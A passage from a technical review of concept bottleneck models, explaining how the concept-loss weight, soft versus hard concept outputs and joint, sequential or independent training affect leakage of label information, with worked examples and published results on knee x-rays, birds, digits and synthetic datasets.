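Koh and colleagues tried a range of λ values and kept the model with the highest task accuracy among those with high concept accuracy on validation data. This gave λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. They found little trade-off between task and concept accuracy on the x-rays, but joint models predicted bird species better when λ was low enough.

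This rule doesn't account for leakage and may even favour it. If two values of λ give similar concept accuracy, the rule picks the one whose outputs are more useful for predicting the label, and leaked information can make them more useful.

Requiring high concept accuracy may also do little to rule out a low λ. At the chosen λ values, the joint model's root mean square error on the knee findings was 0.543, compared with 0.527 for the sequential model. On the birds, the joint model predicted the concepts slightly better, with an error of 3.1% compared with 3.4%. Because the bird concepts describe species, the model may still predict them accurately when the concept loss has little influence.

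Koh and colleagues also trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 as a control and replaced its concept outputs with the true findings. In their other knee models, replacing just two findings reduced the error on the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In the control, inserting the true values slightly increased the error. They concluded that the control's outputs were less well aligned with the true concepts and that interventions can fail when λ is too small.

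Leakage would explain the result, because replacing an output also removes any extra information that f was using. But at a low λ the outputs may have drifted to a different scale. f would then predict poorly from the true values even if the outputs had carried no extra information. The control shows that the outputs no longer work as the named findings, but it doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

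### Why λ can't be compared across papers

A λ of 0.01 was therefore selected for the birds but given as the example of a failed setting for the knees. This is partly because Koh and colleagues multiply each concept's loss by λ and add up the results, so the total weight on the concept losses grows with the number of concepts. With 112 bird concepts, λ = 0.01 gives a total weight of 1.12. With ten knee findings, it gives only 0.1, while the chosen λ = 1 gives 10.

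A paper that averaged the concept losses instead of summing them would have to write the bird setting as λ = 1.12 rather than 0.01. A reader comparing the two values might conclude that the second model had far stronger concept supervision, although the two objectives would be identical. The later *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sums the losses over both examples and concepts before applying λ.

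The total weight is an incomplete guide too, because in the calculation above the shift in a single output depends on the weight on that concept's own loss, which is still 0.01 for each bird attribute. The total is a better guide if the task gradient is spread over many concepts, so that a is small for each one. Neither number makes the birds and the knees fully comparable.

The losses also have different scales. The knee models use squared error for both the findings and the grade. The bird models use cross-entropy, where a model that guesses evenly among 200 species has a task loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, while an even guess on one yes-or-no concept has a loss of about 0.69. Koh and colleagues also give extra weight to the rarer positive concept labels, because absent attributes outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average. With a nine-to-one weight, the concept loss for an attribute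 that has a 10% chance of being present is lowest when the model outputs 0.5, so these outputs aren't calibrated probabilities even without the influence of the task loss.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses λ differently, in a joint objective that rescales the concept loss by the running average of the task loss divided by that of the concept loss. At the default λ = 1, the two terms therefore contribute about equally throughout training. If the task loss averages 0.5 and the concept loss 0.05, the multiplier on the concept loss is 10, and it changes as the averages change. Comparisons of λ are therefore safest between models that share the same data, losses and way of combining them.

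### Two concepts, with strong and weak supervision

Parisini and colleagues compared soft joint models at λ = 1 and λ = 0.01 on the two-concept problem described earlier, with a hard model for reference. At λ = 0.01, the outputs for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

The label is always positive when the first concept is present, so leakage can help only when it is absent and the label depends entirely on the second concept. The task loss therefore favours a higher first output when only the second concept is present. If, for example, the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the true first concept supplies 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the label, and leakage could add up to 0.5 bits.

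Leakage appears here even though the concept set is complete, meaning that the two concepts fully determine the label. This is probably because the encoder can't identify every concept from its input, as the hard model's uncertain cases near 0.5 suggest, and the task loss can most easily move the outputs the encoder is unsure about.

The team then replaced zero, one or two of the concept outputs with their true values, in random order. The hard model became more accurate with each replacement. The soft models did worse under intervention, and the one with λ = 0.01 did worst.

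This can happen, for example, if both outputs follow the label. They then tend to be high together or low together, so f is rarely trained on one high and one low output. When only the second concept is present, the true values are 0 and 1, so an intervention gives f a correct combination that was rare in its training.

Only the difference between the two soft models can be attributed to λ. The problem is also deliberately simple, which makes the change in the outputs easy to see but gives little indication of how large the effect is in realistic data.

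### Measured leakage as supervision increases

Parisini and colleagues then tested λ more broadly on three synthetic datasets: TabularToy, which is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problem, and two sets of computer-generated images called dSprites and 3dshapes. They made two versions of each dataset, one in which the true concepts share little information and one in which they share more. They trained soft and logit models on all six versions, using λ = 0.01, 1 and 5 for TabularToy and dSprites, and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for 3dshapes. For each model, they measured leakage to the label and between concepts.

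Leakage fell as λ rose. Soft and logit models generally had similarly high leakage at the lowest λ, but raising λ reduced it more in the soft models. The logit models' lowest leakage was also significantly higher than the soft models', which fits the calculation for confident logits.

A few pairs of models show roughly how large the effect is. The team replaced every concept output, then measured how much lower the accuracy was than that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

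| Dataset | Form of the outputs | λ | Shortfall in accuracy after replacing every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft | 5 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit | 5 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit | 5 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft | 0.1 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft | 0.01 | 0.674 |

On 3dshapes, a label predictor trained on the true concepts was always right, so the shortfall of 0.674 means that the model with λ = 0.01 was right only about a third of the time after the replacements. With λ = 0.1, the replacements did no harm. Both models predicted the concepts perfectly beforehand, so the images leave little doubt about them. The calculation for concepts that are certain would therefore suggest an abrupt change below some value of λ, but two values are too few to establish such a threshold. The team also picked pairs of models with similar accuracy but different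 amounts of leakage, so the gaps aren't typical of the effect of a tenfold change in λ.

Makonnen and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, conditional mutual information. They generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 features and five possible labels. The true concepts depended on only 160 of the features, but the other 840 also affected the label, so a joint model had plenty of information to leak. As λ rose, the estimated leakage of their soft joint models fell for every number of concepts they tested. They call the experiment preliminary, and it too uses only synthetic data, but because two different measures agree, the trend is less likely to come from one method of estimating leakage.

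### What raising λ can't fix, and what it costs

Parisini and colleagues found that measured leakage in joint models levelled off at a minimum that depended on the type of model, and none of the concept-loss weights they tested brought it to zero in every model. Some models in the table above showed no harm from interventions, but the team warns that good performance under intervention doesn't prove that leakage is absent. The remaining leakage may not all come from the task gradient, since sequential training can leak without one.

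Training often became worse when λ was above roughly 10, with some models learning the task poorly and others leaking more than at moderate values. The objective alone doesn't predict this, because the best f still minimises the task loss however large λ is. A problem in the training process seems more likely. For instance, if the concept loss makes up nearly all of the total loss, a rule that stops training when the total levels off could do so before f has learned the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend using measured leakage to find a middle range of λ for each type of model.

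A limited label predictor creates leakage that more concept supervision often can't remove. The team tested linear label predictors on tasks where the label wasn't a linear function of the concepts. Even with the true concepts, these predictors reached only 68.7% accuracy on TabularToy, 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% when the task was linear. A jointly trained encoder can make up the difference by doing some of the missing calculation and putting the result in the concept outputs. Leakage was higher with the unsuitable predictor in seven of nine combinations of dataset and λ, and a high λ generally did not compensate for it. Giving the label predictor a hidden layer would address this cause more directly.

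The effect of λ also depends on whether the concept loss applies to everything that f receives. Concept embedding models pass f a vector of several numbers for each concept, but the concept loss applies only to a probability computed from those numbers, so the vector can also carry other information without penalty. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision typically increased leakage between concepts in these models.

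When concepts are missing, reducing leakage directly lowers task accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, the highest values of λ typically brought leakage about the label down to the level of models with the full set, but leakage between concepts remained significantly higher. Label predictors trained on the true values of the remaining concepts reached 78.6% accuracy on TabularToy, 74.9% on dSprites and 65.5% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% for those with all the concepts. A joint model with an equally capable label predictor can exceed the lower accuracies only by leaking, so a λ large enough to prevent leakage would also remove the extra accuracy.

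## Why sequential training still leaks

In sequential training, the task loss does not update the concept encoder g. But g still computes its outputs from the whole input, and those outputs can vary in ways that happen to help predict the label.

The extra information in the concept outputs can be induced or incidental. Induced information is what the task loss puts there, as in the earlier example of two knees whose narrowing outputs moved apart because their grades differed. Incidental information is already in the outputs as a side effect of predicting the concepts, and f learns to use it. Joint training allows both kinds, but sequential training allows only incidental information.

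If a sequential and an independent model share an encoder, they have the same leakage under definitions based on the mutual information I(Ĉ;Y), which depends only on the encoder and the data. But only the sequential model's label predictor f trains on the predicted concepts Ĉ and can learn what small variations in them reveal about the label Y.

### Odd or even, with two digits missing

Margeloiu and colleagues argued that training an encoder separately from the task does not push it to learn the label. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether separate training is enough to prevent leakage, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5".

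The training and test images included no fours or fives, and had equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. A label predictor given the true concept values sees the same two zeros each time, so it can only guess and should be right 50% of the time.

First, g, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, was trained to predict the two concepts, although the correct answer was always "no". Then g was frozen, and f, a network of the same design, was trained to predict odd or even from g's two probabilities. On the test images, f was right 69% of the time. For a balanced yes-or-no label, that accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the label, while the true concepts supply none. Because g was trained without the task loss, all of this information was incidental.

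Outputs that should all be zero can carry information because a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero. Training pushes every output down, but the logits stay finite and differ from image to image. One digit might get 0.0001 and another 0.003. A reader would take both to mean "not a four", but f can learn to treat them differently.

To find out what the outputs contained, Mahinpei and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images differ most. An image's position along the first of these directions alone predicted whether its digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. This position had a correlation of −0.72 with the output for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the output for "is a 5". The two probabilities therefore gave f approximate information about each image's position, which was useful for the task.

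Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, with threes and fours as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with hard concepts. With no digits missing, the gap was smaller, at 64.2% and 59.6%. The result for hard concepts is close to the 60% expected from getting all the threes and fours right, which are a fifth of the digits, and guessing half of the rest correctly. If the encoder recognised nearly all the threes and fours, the model with probabilities was right for only about 55% of the other digits. Much of the leakage in the original test may therefore depend on the encoder being trained without examples of either concept.

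### Distance from the decision boundary

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A concept's decision boundary is the surface where the encoder's output is exactly 0.5. In its last layer, the encoder takes a weighted sum of internal features h(x), so its output is

$$\hat c=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big)=\sigma\big(\lVert w\rVert\,d(x)\big)$$

where w and b are the weights and offset of that layer, and d(x) is the distance of the features from the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. A hard concept keeps only the sign. A probability also keeps the distance, and since σ gives a different output for every distance, f could in principle recover d(x) exactly. The output therefore reflects the position of the input in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, whether or not that position has anything to do with the concept.

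Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with BLOBS, a dataset of four clusters of points in a plane. It has one concept, and knowing that concept doesn't help predict the label. The table shows the outputs at the cluster centres for a simple encoder whose boundary is the horizontal axis and whose logit is twice a point's height above that axis.

| Cluster centre | True concept | Label | Concept output |
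|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

After thresholding, the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each value occurs equally often with both labels. Before thresholding, all four clusters have different outputs, so f can learn to map 0.02 and 0.88 to label 0, and 0.12 and 0.98 to label 1. The encoder only had to learn which points lie above the axis, but its output also shows how far above or below they are.

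Lockhart and colleagues trained a small neural network as the encoder and used a label predictor that gives each point the majority label among the three training points with the most similar concept outputs. Accuracy over 20 runs averaged 85.6% with concept probabilities and 49.5% with hard concepts. With probabilities, individual runs ranged from 64.2% to 96.2%, so the amount of incidental information the label predictor can use varies widely even with the same encoder design.

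On this account, soft outputs leak when the label varies with distance from the concept boundary. If all four cluster centres in BLOBS lay one unit from the horizontal axis, the simple encoder in the table would output 0.12 at both lower centres and 0.88 at both upper ones. Each value would then occur with both labels, so it couldn't help predict the label.

### More concepts carry more of the input

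A single output gives the input's distance from one boundary. Each further concept with a different boundary adds another distance, and together the distances narrow down where the input lies. In a plane, for example, the signed distances from two crossing lines locate any point. Adding concepts should therefore increase leakage even if the concepts are meaningless.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, using 500 of each for training and 500 for testing. To make a concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1, added up each image's weighted pixel values, and marked the concept true if the total fell below a random threshold. They trained the encoder on these concepts, froze it, and trained f to predict whether the digit was odd or even from the encoder's probabilities. For comparison, they trained another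 label predictor on the binary concept values. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with probabilities (%) | Accuracy with binary values (%) | Advantage of probabilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 65.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 14.1 |

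The advantage of probabilities grew with each increase in the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, accuracy was within seven percentage points of the 99% that a similar network achieved directly from the pixels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reverses this finding, reporting that hard concepts leak more than soft ones.

However, the random concepts were probably related to the label. None of the pixel weights is negative, so each total largely reflects how much ink the image contains, and zeros and sixes tend to contain more ink than ones and sevens. This would help explain why even the binary values predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy. The accuracy gained by using probabilities instead of binary values is therefore a better indicator of leakage than the accuracy with probabilities alone.

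In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used a dataset so simple that a frozen encoder could almost copy its input. Each point had two features, and exactly one of three concepts was true for it. A label predictor trained on the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, while a network trained directly on the features reached 99.3%. The sequential model reached 95.9%, although its encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. A plot of the concept outputs looked like a slightly distorted version of the original data.

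That encoder passed on unbounded scores. When the team used sigmoid outputs instead, accuracy fell to 89.5%. A sigmoid squeezes together points far from the boundary. For example, logits of 6 and 8 become probabilities that differ by only 0.002, and f has more trouble learning from such a small difference. The amount of leakage therefore depends on the encoder's design as well as on the concepts. Real images are also much harder to copy than two features, because a handful of outputs can't preserve thousands of pixels.

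### What a perfect encoder would still leak

Better concept training can remove some incidental information. In the test with missing digits, the true probability of a four was zero for every image, so an encoder that output exactly zero each time would have leaked nothing.

Sequential training can still leak label information when the input leaves a concept uncertain. The encoder output that minimises the expected concept loss is then the true probability of the concept given the input, and this probability can itself reveal the label. Suppose half the knees in a dataset have severe arthritis, the rest have mild arthritis, and bone spurs are equally common in both groups. In mild cases, the x-ray always shows clearly whether there is a spur. In severe cases, the joint is so distorted that the chance of a spur given the x-ray is always 0.5. Knowing whether a knee has a spur doesn't help predict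 severity, but a perfect encoder outputs 0.5 for every severe knee and 0 or 1 for every mild one, so its output fully determines the label.

Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset with this structure, on which probabilities gave 99.7% accuracy and hard concepts 51.9%. They treat this uncertainty as useful information that a model should keep, but it counts as leakage by the inequality I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). A radiologist who replaces 0.5 with the correct value for the spur also removes the information that f was using to predict severity. To reduce leakage, they run the encoder many times with random units switched off, threshold each prediction and average the results. This lowered accuracy on BLOBS to 49.7% but kept it at 95.2% on the dataset where uncertainty reveals the label.

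Calibration doesn't remove incidental information either. Ragkousis and Parbhoo adjust the outputs of a frozen encoder so that, for instance, a concept with an output of 0.7 is present about 70% of the time. They argue that people can then understand rules based on these probabilities, whereas the probabilities from a joint model don't reflect the encoder's real confidence. But for yes-or-no concepts, their method only rescales and shifts the logit before applying the sigmoid. Outputs that differed before the adjustment still differ afterwards, so they carry the same information about the label.

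### Whether sequential training leaks less than joint training

Parisini and colleagues write that sequential models are known to leak about as much as joint ones, and cite Mahinpei and colleagues. Ragkousis and Parbhoo cite the same paper for the claim that joint models leak more, because the label predictor can shape the concept probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on the digits and the two-feature dataset, but joint training on the problem with three independent numbers. Their results show that sequential models can leak, but because the tasks differed, they don't show how much sequential models leak compared with joint ones.

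A frozen encoder passes on only the label information that concept training left in its outputs, while joint training can add information that helps f predict the label. One would therefore expect joint models to leak more than sequential ones when the concepts leave out a lot of useful information and the frozen encoder's outputs contain little of it.

The knee models that used a single finding fit this expectation. Averaged over the ten findings, the sequential models' error was about 0.05 below the concept oracle's, while the joint models' error was 0.22 below it. When Margeloiu and colleagues used all ten findings, both types of model had an error of 0.42. Joint training no longer had an advantage in predicting the grade, though the two types of model may still leak different amounts.

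The results are more mixed on the three datasets that Ragkousis and Parbhoo used. The table shows how many percentage points of task accuracy each scheme gained over independent training.

| Dataset | Gain from sequential training | Gain from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST | 7.2 | 49.9 |
| Birds, 45 concepts | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| MIMIC | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Leakage explains only part of these gains, because f also learns to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. This happens in both schemes, so it is unlikely to explain why joint training gained almost 43 points more than sequential training on Morpho-MNIST. On the bird dataset, sequential training achieved about three quarters of the joint model's gain, probably because the bird concepts describe species. On MIMIC, neither scheme gained much.

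*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also compares all three schemes on the birds. It measures how well the concepts match features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split another network's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. Independent and sequential models had almost the same results, as expected, because their encoders have the same training objective. Joint models matched the autoencoder features more closely on some measures but covered fewer of them. The task loss therefore seems to change what the encoder learns, but the comparison doesn't show whether that change is leakage.

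Researchers have developed more direct measures of leakage, but some of the main studies did not apply them to sequential models. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) compares how well each concept output predicts the other concepts with how well that concept's true values predict them. All the concept bottleneck models in its benchmark were jointly trained. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in joint models and in independent models with hard concepts.

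This gap matters for a popular group of models that need few or no human concept labels. In these models, a language model typically proposes the concepts, and a separate model, trained on images and text, scores how well each concept fits an image. The label predictor then trains on those scores. Parisini and colleagues point out that this is sequential training, and that the scores may carry information about the label beyond the named concepts. They suggest measuring this leakage on datasets where people have labelled the concepts, so researchers can compare the scores with true values.

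## What independent training prevents and what it costs in accuracy

In sequential training, the label predictor f learns from the outputs of the encoder g, so it can learn which small variations in those outputs go with which label. Independent training prevents this by training f only on true concept values and g only on concept labels. The outputs of g may still contain extra information, but no training step rewards g for adding it or f for using it. Independent training usually lowers task accuracy somewhat, and the drop is largest when important concepts are missing.

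### What f can do with outputs it never trained on

In the invented bone-spur example, the encoder's outputs for knees with a spur were 0.9 if the arthritis was severe and 0.7 if it was mild. For knees without a spur, they were 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. An f trained on these outputs could identify severity every time. If f is trained on the true spur values instead, it gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.75 with a spur and 0.25 without one, and its estimate rises steadily for values in between. Given the encoder's outputs, it predicts "severe" for 0.9 and 0.7 and "mild" for 0.3 and 0.1, so it is right for 75% of knees, the same as with the true values.

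Some of the extra information still affects f's predictions. Because f outputs a higher probability for an input of 0.9 than for 0.7, it ranks severe knees above mild ones more often than it could with the true values, and the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The AUC rises only because the encoder happened to give the higher output in each pair to the severe knee. If it had given the severe knee the lower output, the AUC would have fallen to 0.56, and f could not have learned that the order was reversed.

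The knee models with a single finding behaved much like this example. In the results of Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent model had a slightly lower error than the concept oracle on six of the ten findings, although both use the same f. The independent model's concept predictions can fall between the scores that radiologists assign, and some of that detail apparently helped f by accident.

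### What g can still learn from the concept labels

Even without a task loss, g can rely on features that merely accompany a concept. For example, if every crow in the training data has the label "black wings", g can also use the shape of the head to predict that label.

Researchers look for this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found misplaced maps for bill shape in both joint and independent models, in addition to those for wing pattern and leg colour described earlier. The bill shape problem persisted across three ways of computing the maps, even in photographs where both models predicted the concept correctly. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

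Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the test with a different image network and another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for a prediction back through the network layer by layer. All three training schemes again produced maps that covered most of the bird. In the independent model, the most influential point was on average about 100 pixels from the relevant body part, in images 299 pixels wide. With Integrated Gradients, that distance was about a third greater, so the measured distance depends on the method as well as the model.

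They suspected that the cause was the species-level labels, which give male and female mallards the same concept list even though the two look different. The follow-up, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), tested this with 10,000 computer-generated images of three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, and the task was to name the poker hand.

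When the hands came from the full deck of 52 cards, encoders trained only on concept labels relied mainly on the correct card for each concept. Most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on that card, compared with 33% if relevance were spread evenly over all three cards. A second version of the dataset used one fixed set of cards for each type of hand. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the encoder could predict any one of them from the others. Most concepts no longer had their relevance on the correct card, although concept accuracy was 99.98%. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands.

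The pattern was less clear in chest x-rays. When each x-ray had its own labels, the maps for different findings highlighted different regions in both joint and independent models. When the team kept only x-rays with one combination of findings, the maps for all the findings looked similar. But even with varied labels, no finding had more than about 40% of its positive relevance inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, and some findings had a larger share there when the x-rays were restricted to one combination. The labels therefore seem to have more influence on which regions g uses than the choice between joint and independent training does, though the evidence from real images is weaker than the evidence from the cards.

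The concept predictor g can use the wrong part of the image without leaking. If g always outputs exactly 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise, its output contains nothing beyond the concept, even if g uses only the head. Leakage becomes possible when the output varies with the features that accompany the concept, for instance when g assigns a higher probability to black wings on a crow than on a blackbird.

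### Passing on only zeros and ones

Thresholding removes these differences in confidence. If g outputs 0.97 for the crow and 0.88 for the blackbird, f receives a 1 for both. Thresholding also gives f the same kind of input at test time as in training. In the earlier tests with missing digits, it brought accuracy back to almost exactly the level achievable from the concepts alone.

Independent training prevents f from learning to exploit g's mistakes, but those mistakes can still carry information about severity and improve f's predictions by chance. Suppose again that three quarters of severe knees and a quarter of mild ones have a spur, and that g uses general signs of severity as a clue. It detects every real spur, but it also reports a nonexistent one in 10% of all severe knees, so its concept accuracy is 95%. An f trained on the true values predicts "severe" whenever its input indicates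 a spur. Its accuracy is 75% with the true values and 80% with g's outputs. The model predicts severity better than the concept oracle because all of g's false reports occur in severe knees.

A long list of hard concepts can also reveal a lot about the input, because each one indicates to f which side of a boundary the input is on. In a plane, ten straight boundaries can create up to 56 regions and a hundred up to 5,051, so their combined values can locate a point quite precisely. With more input features, the number of possible regions grows much faster as boundaries are added.

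The 112 bird concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, while 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of the 11,788 photographs its own code. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that every species in this dataset has its own concept profile. An independent f can therefore work like a lookup table from profiles to species. This isn't leakage under the definitions used here, because the true concepts already identify the species. But it means that a large set of hard concepts does little to limit the information f can receive.

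### Accuracy with and without corrections

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network with the same structure but no concept loss. The table gives root mean square errors for the knees and percentages for the birds. The ranges are two standard deviations across random starts.

| Model | Error on the knee grade | Error on the bird species | Error on the knee findings | Error on the bird concepts |
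|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 | – | – |

On the knee data, independent training reduced accuracy little if at all. Its error was 0.017 higher than that of the other two schemes, which is within its own variation between runs, and it was no worse than the standard network. On the bird data, it was 4.1 percentage points worse than joint training but about the same as sequential training. Training f on the outputs of a frozen encoder therefore made no measurable difference, and the drop in accuracy relative to joint training comes from keeping the task loss away from g.

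Independent training's accuracy disadvantage can also disappear when the test images change. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A model that had learned to associate robins with the sky would be tested on robins on grass. Joint and independent training both had an error of 48.2%, compared with 49.6% for sequential training and 62.7% for the standard network. Joint training may have lost its advantage because it had relied partly on the background. But concept errors also roughly doubled in every scheme, which could have hidden any remaining difference.

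When the concepts are complete and easy to see, independent training can give the highest task accuracy. On the playing cards with varied hands, the independent models of Furby and colleagues reached 99.4% task accuracy, compared with 98.8% for sequential and 96.0% for joint training. All three predicted the concepts almost perfectly, so the true concepts gave f nearly all the information required for the task. The team tuned the training settings separately for each scheme, which may explain some of the joint models' lower accuracy.

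There is also a theoretical case in which independent training beats a standard network. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear problem with d input features and k concepts, where the label depends on the input only through the concepts. They compared the two models' excess error, the part that more training data could remove. With a large amount of data, the ratio between them satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent model}}{\text{excess error of standard model}}\le\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

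where r is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the label. With 1,000 features, ten concepts and r = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. With equal noise, it is at most about 0.5. The advantage comes from having to learn only k numbers from the noisy labels instead of d. The result assumes a complete concept set, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefit when important concepts are missing.

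The ranking on the knees reversed when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted findings with the true ones. The independent model, which had been slightly worse before the corrections, now had the lowest error. This fits the training objectives, because only the independent f learned from true values. Correcting every finding turns an independent model into the concept oracle. In the tests by Margeloiu and colleagues, that reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.16, so most of the independent model's error came from mistakes about the findings.

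Correcting concepts also helped the independent model more than the others on the bird dataset. This may be partly because it could take the true concept values directly, whereas Koh and colleagues had to correct the other models with stand-in logits.

The design of f also affects how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f in their knee models with a single linear layer, accuracy before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. This happened even in the independent model, where full correction gives f exactly the kind of input it trained on. They could not explain this result. The grade may not be a linear function of the findings, in which case a linear f would make errors even with the true values. Those errors would be hard to notice before correction, when mistakes about the findings cause most of the error.

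### When g is unsure about a concept

An independently trained f learns from concept values of 0 or 1 but often receives probabilities from g when the model is used. Suppose f has learned a steep rule for a single concept, f(c) = σ(10c − 5), which gives a probability of 0.007 when the concept is absent and 0.993 when it is present. If g outputs 0.7, f returns σ(2), or 0.88. But if the concept has a 70% chance of being present, the prediction should be 0.7 × 0.993 + 0.3 × 0.007, or about 0.70. The model is overconfident even though g's probability is correct and f is accurate for concept values of 0 and 1.

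In general, an independent model with soft concepts calculates the left side of the following comparison, while the correct prediction for a complete concept set is the right side:

$$f\big(\mathbb E[c\mid x]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\big[f(c)\mid x\big]$$

The two are equal if f is a straight line, but they usually differ if it curves. Sequential and joint training let f learn to correct for the difference, and the accuracy they gain this way is legitimate.

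*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a hard model that is trained independently. At test time, the model draws 200 sets of zeros and ones according to the concept probabilities, runs the label predictor f on each set and averages the predictions. Unlike with thresholding, a concept with a probability of 0.7 is present in about 70% of the draws, so the probabilities still affect the final prediction even though f only receives zeros and ones.

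They tested the model on the birds and on hospital records. On the records, it had to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as "mild fever" and "severe hypotension", that each add a set number of points. Both concept sets are complete. The table gives percentages, and a concept prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | Records: all concepts correct | Records: score correct | Birds: all concepts correct | Birds: species correct |
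|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard, independent | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

On the hospital records, the hard and soft independent models used the same network sizes and number of passes through the data. Averaging over definite values raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.6%, which closed a third of the 2.1-point gap to joint training at λ = 1.

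Havasi and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to an encoder that is too inflexible. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent that some concepts exclude each other. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each equally likely. Sampling the two concepts separately would give the animal both in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter, so half of the inputs to f would be impossible combinations that never occurred in its training. A soft model trained on the outputs of g can learn what two predictions of 0.5 mean, but an independent f cannot.

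Their solution is the model with linked concepts in the last row, which they call autoregressive. It predicts the concepts in order, taking the earlier values into account. If it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. On the hospital records, this model reached 48.5%, slightly more than the best joint model, even though f was not trained on predicted concepts. At least for this dataset, independent training therefore lost accuracy because of how g represented uncertainty, and that loss could be removed without leakage. The linked encoder contains an additional small network for each concept, and each pass through the data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

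The bird results are harder to interpret because the hard models had a larger f than the soft ones and trained for at least 150 passes instead of 60. These differences probably explain why the ordinary hard model got all the concepts right for 68.0% of photographs and the soft independent model for only 48.1%, even though their encoders had the same training objective. Havasi and colleagues blame leakage for the soft models' poor concept accuracy, but leakage can't be the reason in the independent model, because its encoder never received the task loss. Its concept accuracy was also almost the same as that of the joint models with λ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

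The figures support the idea that bird concepts depend on each other. If each concept had an error rate of 3.4%, as in Koh and colleagues' work, and the errors were unrelated, only about 2% of photographs would have all 112 concepts right. The actual share was far higher in all but one model. Errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of photographs, as would happen if g confused one species with another and got many concepts wrong at once.

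When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts in these experiments, independent training had an even clearer advantage than before. The soft independent model and both hard models improved as they received true concepts, while the sequential and joint models quickly became less accurate and still made mistakes when given every true concept.

### Logits and probabilities as inputs

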